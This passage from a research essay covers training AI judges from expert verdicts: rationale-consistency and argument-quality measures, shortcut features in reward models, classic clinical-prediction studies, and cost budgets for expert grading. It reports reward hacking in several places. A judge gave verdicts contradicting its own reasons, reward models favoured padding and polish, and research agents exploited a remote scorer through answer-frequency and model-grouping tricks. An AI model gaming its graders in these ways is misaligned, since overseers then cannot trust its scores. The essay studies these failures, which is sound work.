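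Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini gave the right verdict about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The team calls such cases *deceptive alignment*, a term that usually means a model is hiding its aims. But o3-mini's answer relied on appearances, and it can be explained without hidden aims.

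A score of 0.4 means that a judge model listed, on average, 40% of the human's points, not that 60% of its right verdicts rest on wrong reasons. The lists had a fixed length, so a judge limited to five points could score at most 0.71 on a case with seven human points. A judge also gets no credit for a good reason that the annotator didn't write down. Two people can agree on a verdict and explain it differently, so the natural comparison would be the share of points that a second annotator lists. The score is more useful for comparing judges than for measuring how far any of them falls short. These comparisons seem fairly stable, because two different matching models gave nearly identical scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on creative writing labelled by other annotators.

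The team also used the measure in training. For each list, they worked out a *rationale reward* that is higher when the matching reasons come first. At each matching item, take the share of the list so far that matches, then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. Suppose the annotator gave four reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. The reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the first and second match instead, it is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The full reward is:

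reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

The outcome reward, which is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, is multiplied by the reward for reasons. The judge therefore gets a reward only when its verdict is right and at least one of its reasons matches. The multiplication proved necessary because, when the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge learned to write good reasons and then give verdicts that contradicted them, which fails the working-reasons test.

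This experiment is valuable because the judge used for comparison also wrote reasons before scoring, so the two judges differed only in how they were rewarded. When Ye and Benton compared critiques with scores, only one of the two judges wrote an assessment before scoring.

| Measure, for the 30-billion-parameter judge | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
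| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Creative-writing score of a policy trained against the judge | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Score of the same policy on hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench test judges on pairs of answers. The margins of error overlap on hard prompts, but the other gains look reliable. A smaller judge improved by about six points on average across the two benchmarks.

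During training, the two judges earned almost the same outcome reward, so they matched the human verdicts about equally well on cases like those they were learning from. The difference between them appeared on other benchmarks and in the work of a policy. The pharmacist's two judges would show the same pattern.

Rationale consistency was 0.25 before training, fell to 0.21 with training on verdicts alone and rose to 0.37 with training on verdicts and reasons. The judge trained only on verdicts increasingly praised the winner without comparing it with the loser. Another model counted this fault in 18% of the judge's reasons before training and 62% afterwards, but in almost none with the combined reward. Learning to give human reasons carried over poorly to creative writing, a new kind of work, where the combined reward raised rationale consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25. Its main benefit there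 was avoiding the decline to 0.17 that followed training on verdicts alone.

People supplied the reference reasons in this study, and models split them up and matched them. Wang and colleagues argue that collecting reasons adds little to the cost, because asking annotators to explain themselves is already a common way to get careful verdicts. They doubt that models can supply the reference reasons instead, because even the best models recovered few of the human reasons.

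### Reasons that justify and reasons that decide

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, assess a judge's reasons without comparing them with human reasons. They point out that an argument can differ from a human reference and still be sound, or resemble it and rely on false claims. Their method, DeCert, treats the judge's written reasons as an argument for its verdict and has models assess the argument in three ways. *Soundness* is whether the claims are true of the two answers and follow from one another. *Coverage* is whether they address the differences that matter, which a model lists without seeing the judge's reasons. *Decision support* is whether the claims that pass checking are enough to establish the verdict.

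The last of these assumes the worst about anything the judge left out. Suppose safety has 60% of the weight and cost 40%, and the plans are scored against each other on each criterion from −1 (plan B is far better) to 1 (plan A is far better). A judge chooses A after showing that A is at least 0.2 better on safety, but never mentions cost. Plan B might be far better on cost, so the total could be as low as 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.28, which would favour B. If the judge had also shown that the two plans cost the same, the lowest possible total would be 0.12, which would still favour A.

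DeCert multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so one very low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.52, while their average is 0.63. Training then uses about 8,000 pairs of judgements. In about 3,000 of these pairs, both judgements reached the same correct verdict and only the quality of the argument differed.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained in this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, where it had to pick the right answer in both orders. The same model, trained on the same data but only for its verdicts, scored 73.5% and 48.3%. A Llama judge gained about as much. So supervising a judge's arguments helps even without arguments written by people.

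It doesn't show that the judge has an expert's reasons, however. A model decides which differences matter, and an expert with an unusual standard may care about something else. The judge may also give a valid argument that isn't the reason for its verdict. Suppose the age judge wrote that an 80-year-old's blood test shows poor kidney function, so the full dose is unsafe. The claim is true, covers the main issue and supports the refusal. DeCert would give it a high score, even though the judge would have refused because of the patient's age whatever the blood test showed.

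To test whether a judge relies on a particular feature, it is necessary to change that feature and see whether the verdict changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with scalar reward models, which give no reasons for their scores. A second model compares two answers and proposes a feature that might explain why one scored higher, such as setting out a process in ordered steps. An editing model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as it can. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

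Most plausible explanations failed. For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions only 36% of the time. He and colleagues then trained small models to prefer the explanations that had passed. The best of these reached 48% on new pairs of answers, and the best for two other reward models reached 41% and 45%. Some of the failures may be due to the edits, which were all made by language models, and it is hard to add steps to an answer without also making it longer. Still, an explanation that reads well is weak evidence of what produced a score.

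The same kind of edit would work on a judge that writes its own reasons. If the judge refuses an order and gives the patient's kidneys as the reason, a developer can replace the blood test result with a healthy one, leave the patient's age unchanged, and run the judge again to see whether the verdict changes. This check needs no expert because it compares the judge's verdict with its stated reasons. The expert only has to say whether the reasons that pass the check match her own.

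Kawabata and Sugawara have a result that bears on this from another side. They had models write criteria for a comparison, and measured how far the criteria changed the judge's confidence in the right answer:

shift = P(right answer, with the criteria) − P(right answer, without them)

For most comparisons the shift was close to zero. The best and worst criteria changed the judges' accuracy considerably, so the judges could respond to criteria, but the typical list made little difference to the verdict. A list that spells out what the judge was going to consider anyway would also leave its confidence unchanged, so a small shift doesn't prove that the judge ignored the list.

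The reasons attributed to a model can also be the ones it relies on and still be wrong. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They used two methods to pick out the passages behind its predictions. To check those passages, they compared the classifier's confidence in its prediction across three versions of a case. If it is 90% confident with the full text, 85% with the passages alone and 60% without them, the passages are nearly sufficient for the prediction, and removing them lowers its confidence by 30 points.

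By these measures, the passages did drive the predictions, but legal experts found that they differed substantially from the reasons a lawyer would give. In ten cases, one expert marked the passages that seemed to support a violation, and a second assessed those passages alongside the ones from the two methods. Ten cases is a small sample, and the classifier, LEGAL-BERT, dates from 2020. But the study used human experts, which is rare in this literature, and it shows that a model's reasons can be bad even when the explanation reports them faithfully.

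Namazov and colleagues also found why earlier classifiers might have learned the wrong thing. One widely used dataset labelled 3,549 training cases as having no violation, but only 652 of them deserved the label. Most of the others were applications that the court had declared inadmissible without deciding whether there had been a violation. A model could score well on these labels by learning to recognise inadmissible applications, and more data labelled the same way would not help it tell the two reasons for the label apart.

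### Shortcuts in preference data

Judges trained on people's choices can pick up features that accompany good answers, such as length and polish, just as the age judge picked up age. He and colleagues ran their explainer on 50 pairs of answers scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found six features that seemed to raise the score without improving the answer. In the example below, the question is how accurate a model will be after an update, and the plain reply is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

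| Feature | What it adds to the plain reply |
|---|---|
| Padding | A second sentence that repeats the first |
| Polish | More formal words, such as "anticipate" for "expect" |
| Mirroring | The user's own figures, repeated back |
| Breadth | A remark about other measures nobody asked for |
| Assertiveness | "Should" in place of "can" |
| Quantified uncertainty | A statement of 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

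The same reward model also rewarded features that do make answers better, such as addressing the request directly and breaking a procedure into steps. Rewarding direct answers without digressions seems inconsistent with rewarding padding. Presumably the model rewards each for some kinds of request, so a list of such features is a poor summary of its standard.

The study examined a trained reward model rather than the human choices it was trained on. Its results therefore do not show whether the raters preferred polished wording or the model overgeneralised from polished answers that were also better. Training on cases that separate polish from quality should correct an overgeneralisation, but if the raters themselves preferred polish, their verdicts are faulty and collecting more of them will not help.

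He and colleagues built such cases by taking pairs from existing preference data and having GPT-4o add one of the features to the worse answer, leaving the better answer unchanged. The pairs give a reward model examples in which the more polished answer is rejected. Training the welfare networks on claimants who failed only one condition uses the same idea.

Adding the special pairs to the training data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 70.2 to 78.7 on a benchmark of attempts to exploit reward models. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of that gain did not depend on the special pairs. They did account for most of the improvement on a second benchmark, which tests for biases in judges. The score there rose from 69.0 to 70.1 with ordinary data and to 74.5 with the special pairs. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, fell slightly with either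 kind of extra data.

Language models were used to help decide which features counted as shortcuts, and an expert might disagree with the choices. For example, many researchers would want a plan to state how sure its author is of each estimate. The 80–90% in the example is uninformative because the reply has no basis for it, but a judge trained to disregard stated uncertainty would also disregard it when it is well founded. An expert therefore has to say which features are incidental, but reviewing a handful of features takes her far less time than grading thousands of answers.

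### When verdicts alone are enough

There is a serious case for ignoring the experts' reasons. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists and trainees who had judged from questionnaire scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the clinician's own verdicts. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit these formulas, yet on average they predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with a correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28.

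The usual explanation is that a clinician applies a sensible policy unevenly. She gets tired or gives too much weight to one striking score, while the formula applies the same policy without these lapses. A developer who wants consistent verdicts on a lot of similar work could reasonably prefer such a formula to the expert, without needing to know whether it reflects her reasons.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula needs little of a clinician's reasoning to predict well. On Goldberg's patients, formulas with randomly chosen weights did almost as well as those with the clinicians' own weights, with a correlation of 0.30, provided that each score counted in the right direction. Equal weights did better than the clinicians' own, at 0.34. This suggests that a few verdicts, or none, may be enough for good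 predictions once somebody has chosen the right inputs. It also means that a formula's success is almost no evidence that it has captured how a particular expert weighs one consideration against another.

Those results depend on conditions that psychologists could take for granted. People who understood the questionnaire had already chosen the scores. The new patients resembled those used to develop the formula, and nobody was adjusting their answers to get a particular verdict.

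The first condition fails when a case turns on a fact that the formula doesn't include. Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema this evening. Anyone who learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula's prediction. Similarly, a research plan might depend on a dataset that its owner withdrew last week.

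The second fails when facts that used to go together no longer do. On the pharmacist's first ward, age and kidney function always led to the same verdict, so the age judge was always right. On a ward where they lead to different verdicts for one patient in five, it is right 80% of the time. This drop can't be predicted from its accuracy on the first ward, because it depends only on the new patients.

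Training a policy breaks the third condition, and usually the second, because a policy can create cases where the shortcut and the real reason lead to different verdicts. If a judge passes the similar-cases test but fails the changed-fact test, one would expect over-optimisation.

For grading a stable stream of work, then, the similar-cases test may be enough, with random checks to catch a change in the stream. For training a policy, a judge needs to pass the changed-fact test on the features that the policy can alter. The tests of stated and working reasons are useful mainly for choosing which facts to vary. A judge's written reasons can guide that choice if they actually produce its verdicts, but they give false reassurance if the judge doesn't use them.

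No one seems to have run all four tests on a judge trained on a small number of human experts' verdicts. The changed-fact test is probably the one to start with, because an expert can take a case she has already judged, change the one fact that decided it and give a new verdict without rereading the whole case. But she can change only the facts she thinks of, so this test doesn't replace reading the policy's current outputs.

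## When a learned judge costs less than the expert

An expert who edits old cases to test a judge, or reads the policy's latest outputs to find what the judge misses, is still doing paid work. A learned judge saves money only if all the work it takes from her, together with the computing, costs less than having her grade everything herself:

v × (B + R + C) + F + c × N < v × N

| Symbol | Meaning |
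|---|---|
| v | The cost of one expert verdict, which is her hourly rate times the hours it takes |
| N | The number of outputs the judge will grade during its useful life |
| B | The verdicts that build the judge |
| R | The verdicts that refresh it as the policy changes |
| C | The verdicts that check whether it still agrees with her |
| F | The cost of training the judge, in computing and engineers' time |
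| c | The cost of running the judge on one output |

Suppose an expert verdict costs $10.50, the judge takes 7,500 verdicts to build, refresh and check, training it costs $20,000, and running it costs five cents per output. The judge is then cheaper than the expert only if it grades more than about 9,450 outputs.

Doubling the expert's pay lowers this break-even point only to about 8,470, because her pay raises the cost of both options. Whether a judge saves money depends mostly on whether it will grade more outputs than the number of verdicts it uses up. Having many outputs to grade is therefore a better reason to build a judge than having an expensive expert, although a judge that pays for itself saves more when the expert is expensive.

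The condition also assumes that the judge's grades are as good as the expert's. In Ye and Benton's story-writing task, where the expert was itself a model, a judge that needed up to 20 times fewer expert grades recovered about 80% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's grades. Direct training would have reached that 80% before using all its grades, so the saving at equal quality was probably smaller. If the judge also makes one more mistake than the expert in every hundred outputs, and each mistake does $1,000 of damage, the extra mistakes add an average of $10 per output and cancel nearly all the saving on a $10.50 verdict.

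The judge must also be ready in time. Three thousand verdicts at six minutes each take 300 hours, or ten weeks for three specialists who each spare ten hours a week. If the developer replaces the policy after eight weeks, the judge will have learned from the outputs of a model that nobody uses. The expert's standard can change too. A group that grades 1,000 plans a month needs three and a half months to recover the cost of 3,500 verdicts, so the judge never pays for itself if the standard changes every three months.

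### What experts earn in 2026

Most public figures on pay come from Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals by the hour to train and test models for AI developers. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an average of $86 an hour from Mercor's website. Later in the year, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported an average of about $105, citing the company. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reported $111 from Mercor's page for experts and about $125 from a Fast Company interview with Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody. Mercor's home page lists an average contracted rate of $90. The averages may be calculated differently, for example across contracts signed or hours worked, and all of them come from the company.

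Advertised rates are often much higher. The table includes some that Bloomberg found, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Expert | Advertised hourly rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Venture-capital partner | Up to $1,000 | Al Bayan |
| Management consultant or investment banker, at Surge AI | $300–500 | Al Bayan |
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
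| Psychiatrist, at Mercor | Up to $350 | Al Bayan |
| Doctor, at Mercor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed-matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyer, at Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |

These are advertised rates, and they don't show how many hours anyone worked at that price. Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, advertised at least $300 an hour for investment bankers, while Mercor's listing for bankers gives past rates of $100 to $130. Rates also vary widely between platforms. In *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs compared rates advertised in early December. For law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform offered $300 an hour and the worst-paying offered $24.

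A developer who hires through such a company pays more than the expert receives. The investment-research firm Sacra estimates that experts get 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, an expert who earns $105 an hour costs the developer $150 to $175 an hour.

### A budget for grading research plans

The budget below is hypothetical. It assumes that an expert spends six minutes on each plan, as researchers did for the TASTE benchmark, and costs $105 an hour, Mercor's average. It also assumes that training the policy takes 150,000 graded plans, somewhat more than Ye and Benton's direct training used.

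| Expert verdicts | Hours at six minutes each | Cost at six minutes each | Cost at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000, one for every plan | 15,000 | $1,575,000 | $126 million |
| 15,000 (10 times fewer) | 1,500 | $157,500 | $12.6 million |
| 7,500 (20 times fewer) | 750 | $78,750 | $6.3 million |
| 3,000 (50 times fewer) | 300 | $31,500 | $2.5 million |

Ye and Benton matched direct training only with the tenfold reduction, which was on research plans. The larger reductions came from their experiments on stories and gave weaker results. A model stood in for the expert in each case, so the table shows what these savings would be worth if they also held for human experts.

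Even $1.6 million is less than half the $4 million Mercor says it pays its experts every day. A large AI company could afford to have people grade every plan, but it would struggle to get the grades quickly enough. One person working full time would need seven and a half years. If each training step needs 64 grades, a team of 64 experts on call could finish a step in six minutes and the whole run in about six working weeks. But the policy would then learn from 64 people's standards, which may differ as much as the TASTE researchers' did.

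Careful verdicts are much more expensive. The schedule for TASTE comes to about 54 researcher-hours of rating and 36 of discussion, or 90 hours for 92 usable pairs. At $105 an hour, that is $9,450, or about $103 per pair. Three thousand pairs of this quality would cost about $308,000, almost ten times as much as 3,000 quick ratings.

If each verdict takes a full working day, perhaps because the expert has to rerun an analysis, every cost rises 80-fold. The break-even number of outputs hardly changes, but few developers would pay $126 million to have experts grade one kind of work. Without a judge, they would probably not train a policy on that work. The judge, which costs $6.3 million for 7,500 verdicts, is then worth buying only if what the policy learns to do is worth at least that much.

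Rebuilding the judge often reduces the saving. If each build takes 7,500 verdicts and the developer has to build the judge 20 times over the same 150,000 plans, the verdicts cost as much as having the expert grade every plan, and computing costs extra. To save money, each version has to grade more than 7,500 plans before it becomes useless.

### Four premises and their weak points

Someone who expects models to capture expert judgement for less than it costs to keep buying verdicts needs four premises:

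1. A few thousand verdicts are enough to build a judge.
2. The judge keeps agreeing with the expert while a policy trains against it, or needs only occasional repair.
3. Checking whether it still agrees costs little.
4. The expert's standard stays the same for long enough to repay the cost of learning it.

If all four hold, a developer with enough work to grade can stop paying the expert for most of it.

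Ye and Benton, and Asghari and colleagues, measured the largest savings, but their experiments used no human experts. This is the most serious objection to the claim that a few thousand verdicts are enough, because a human specialist's standard may be harder to learn than a model's.

Current practice doesn't suggest that a few people's verdicts are enough, either. In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*, a social worker who trains models through Mercor says that hundreds of people were on her project, 40 of them in her own team. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project for OpenAI that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions, each of which took about two hours. But these people were mostly writing tasks and answers rather than giving verdicts, and a developer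 in a hurry may hire 300 people for a week when three could do the work over a longer period. The premise seems plausible for standards close to those described in models' training data, but unproven for others.

The problem with the second premise is that training keeps rewarding a model for exploiting any flaw in the judge. Even a score based on the right answers can be exploited, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave a team of agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents never saw the true labels and could only submit predictions to a remote program for scoring.

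The agents still found ways around the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct. In programming, they grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often right. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. A learned judge should be easier to exploit because it makes mistakes of its own.

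The best reply to this objection is to refresh the judge, and the premise then depends on how much refreshing costs. Each refresh in Ye and Benton's research-plan task used 1,500 graded plans. At the rates above, human experts would take 150 hours to grade that many and would cost $15,750. A developer could pay for several refreshes and still spend far less than $1.6 million, provided that refreshing keeps working as policies become more capable.

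How much checking costs depends on what the developer wants to find out. If a new fault affects one output in five, a random sample of 20 outputs will contain at least one example with a probability of about 99%. An expert can read 20 plans in two hours, for $210. Measuring a small decline is much more expensive. To estimate an agreement rate of about 70% to within five points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

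1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323 pairs

At TASTE's cost per usable pair, that is about $33,000, slightly more than the cost of the 3,000 quick ratings from which the judge might have been built. Each check must also use the policy's new outputs, so the developer must buy new verdicts every time.

Some checks require even more work from the expert. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert*, an advertisement for a one-off study of how well models do professional work, sought 25 people at $60 to $80 an hour. Each had to complete a task before ranking five models' attempts at it. This probably makes the verdicts better informed, but it means paying for the time spent on the task as well as for the five judgements.

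Developers also need to know that an expert's work is her own. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. As the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she began asking ChatGPT and Copilot how to do it. A developer who cuts the time for verdicts in the same way may end up checking a model against another model's verdicts instead of an expert's.

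The premise that the standard stays the same looks weakest for research. Whether a plan is novel depends on what other people have published, so a plan that was original in January may be routine by June. Standards also differ between companies. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, argues that professional work requires knowledge of how a particular company does a task, including its policies and quality bar. If so, a judge trained for one firm may need new verdicts at the next, and the cost of those verdicts is spread over only that firm's work.

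But a developer doesn't always have to retrain a judge when the facts change. The judge could read the latest papers before deciding whether a plan is novel, just as it reads a patient's blood test before deciding on a dose. By contrast, an expert's preference for experiments that could prove an idea wrong may last for decades. So the premise is reasonable for the lasting parts of a standard, if the developer can supply the changing facts separately.

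### What the market for experts shows

If models are learning expert judgement cheaply, developers should eventually need each kind of expert less, and there are some signs of this. According to Al Bayan, projects in a specialism begin to shrink once the model has learned the skill well enough. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said the model learned so quickly from her corrections that within a few weeks it depended less on her expertise. Dagens PS reports that a mathematician who works for Surge AI writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT then answers them in half an hour. His experience is weaker evidence about judgement, because automatic rewards work best in mathematics.

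Other projects end and nobody tells the workers why. A writer in iFeng's article had been on a project for two days when it stopped, and a supervisor cancelled it several days later. The Turkish news site Bianet describes a consultant for the Russian company Yandex whose team of 30 learned by email that their project was over after two years. A client may have run out of money, changed its plans or disliked the data. Bianet also describes a communications specialist whose work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. The project had tripled its workforce, so we can't tell from her hours whether the model needed less help.

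Meanwhile, total spending is rising fast. Mercor's reported payments to experts rose from about $2 million a day in January to more than $4 million. Its gross revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June, according to Bianet. By November the rate was $3 billion and Mercor had more than 100 customers, according to a post by Foody quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and one company can grow by taking business from others, but growth this large makes a general collapse in demand unlikely.

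Total spending on verdicts can rise even if models learn each skill from fewer of them. Suppose developers need 90% fewer verdicts per skill but train models on 20 times as many skills. If the price per verdict stays the same, total spending doubles. The remaining verdicts may also become more expensive, because easy cases no longer teach the model anything. But the writer in iFeng's article later joined a nearly identical project that also required her to defeat the model, and she earned $8 an hour less with the same amount of time for each task.

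Much of the money also pays for work other than verdicts on individual outputs. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work, according to iFeng, and such rubrics are part of the cost of building a judge. Growth in spending on rubrics could therefore mean that developers expect judges to save more money than they cost, although the rising totals may at first look like evidence of the opposite.

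Settling the matter would require knowing how many expert hours developers buy for each skill, and whether they buy more for the same skill after the model has learned it. Neither Mercor nor its customers seem to publish this. Forecasts differ widely. In an interview for Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), Foody said he planned to increase the number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Economists cited by Al Bayan expect the need for human experts to decline as models improve.

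### Whether research taste has to come from experience

Research taste is the ability to tell which experiments will be worth doing. People who forecast the automation of research disagree about how a model could acquire it. Some think taste comes from running experiments and seeing how they turn out, so models will choose experiments well only long after they have learned to carry them out. Others think a model could learn much of it from existing researchers, through their lab notes, interviews and verdicts.

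The second route needs much better sample efficiency than the first. A researcher's notes and verdicts record only a little of what she learned from years of watching ideas fail. A model would have to recover her taste from that record, or start with weaker taste and compensate by reasoning longer about each plan. The disagreement is about how much of her experience the record contains. Verdicts may be enough to elicit that experience if most of it is there, but the model will need experience of its own if most of hers is tacit and specific to her field.

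Labels from experience cost far more than an expert's verdicts. At $105 an hour, carrying out one of the week-long plans in Ye and Benton's research task would cost about $4,200 in pay and, within the task's budget, up to $7,000 in computing. That is as much as a thousand six-minute verdicts. But the result shows whether the experiment worked, while the expert can only predict it. If her predictions are poor, a judge that learns them is not worth much, even if it is cheap.

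Automated experiments could reduce this cost. Wen and colleagues ran nine agents for a combined 800 hours for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on the true labels was recovered. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days tuning four existing methods, while the agents recovered 97% within five days.

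This shows that models can accumulate experience cheaply when a program grades the result, but it is weaker evidence that they acquire taste. The agents made faster progress when each started with a different research direction. Without those directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. When the team tried one of the best ideas on a production-scale model, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's abilities properly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to depend on the data and models that produced them.

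Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, meaning measures on which agents can improve without merely exploiting them. Choosing a good measure is a matter of research taste, and no program can grade the choice. Even a perfect learned judge would be a poor investment here. A team that designs 20 evaluations a year would have to use the judge for 150 years to save as many expert verdicts as the 3,000 used to train it, so it should keep asking the expert.
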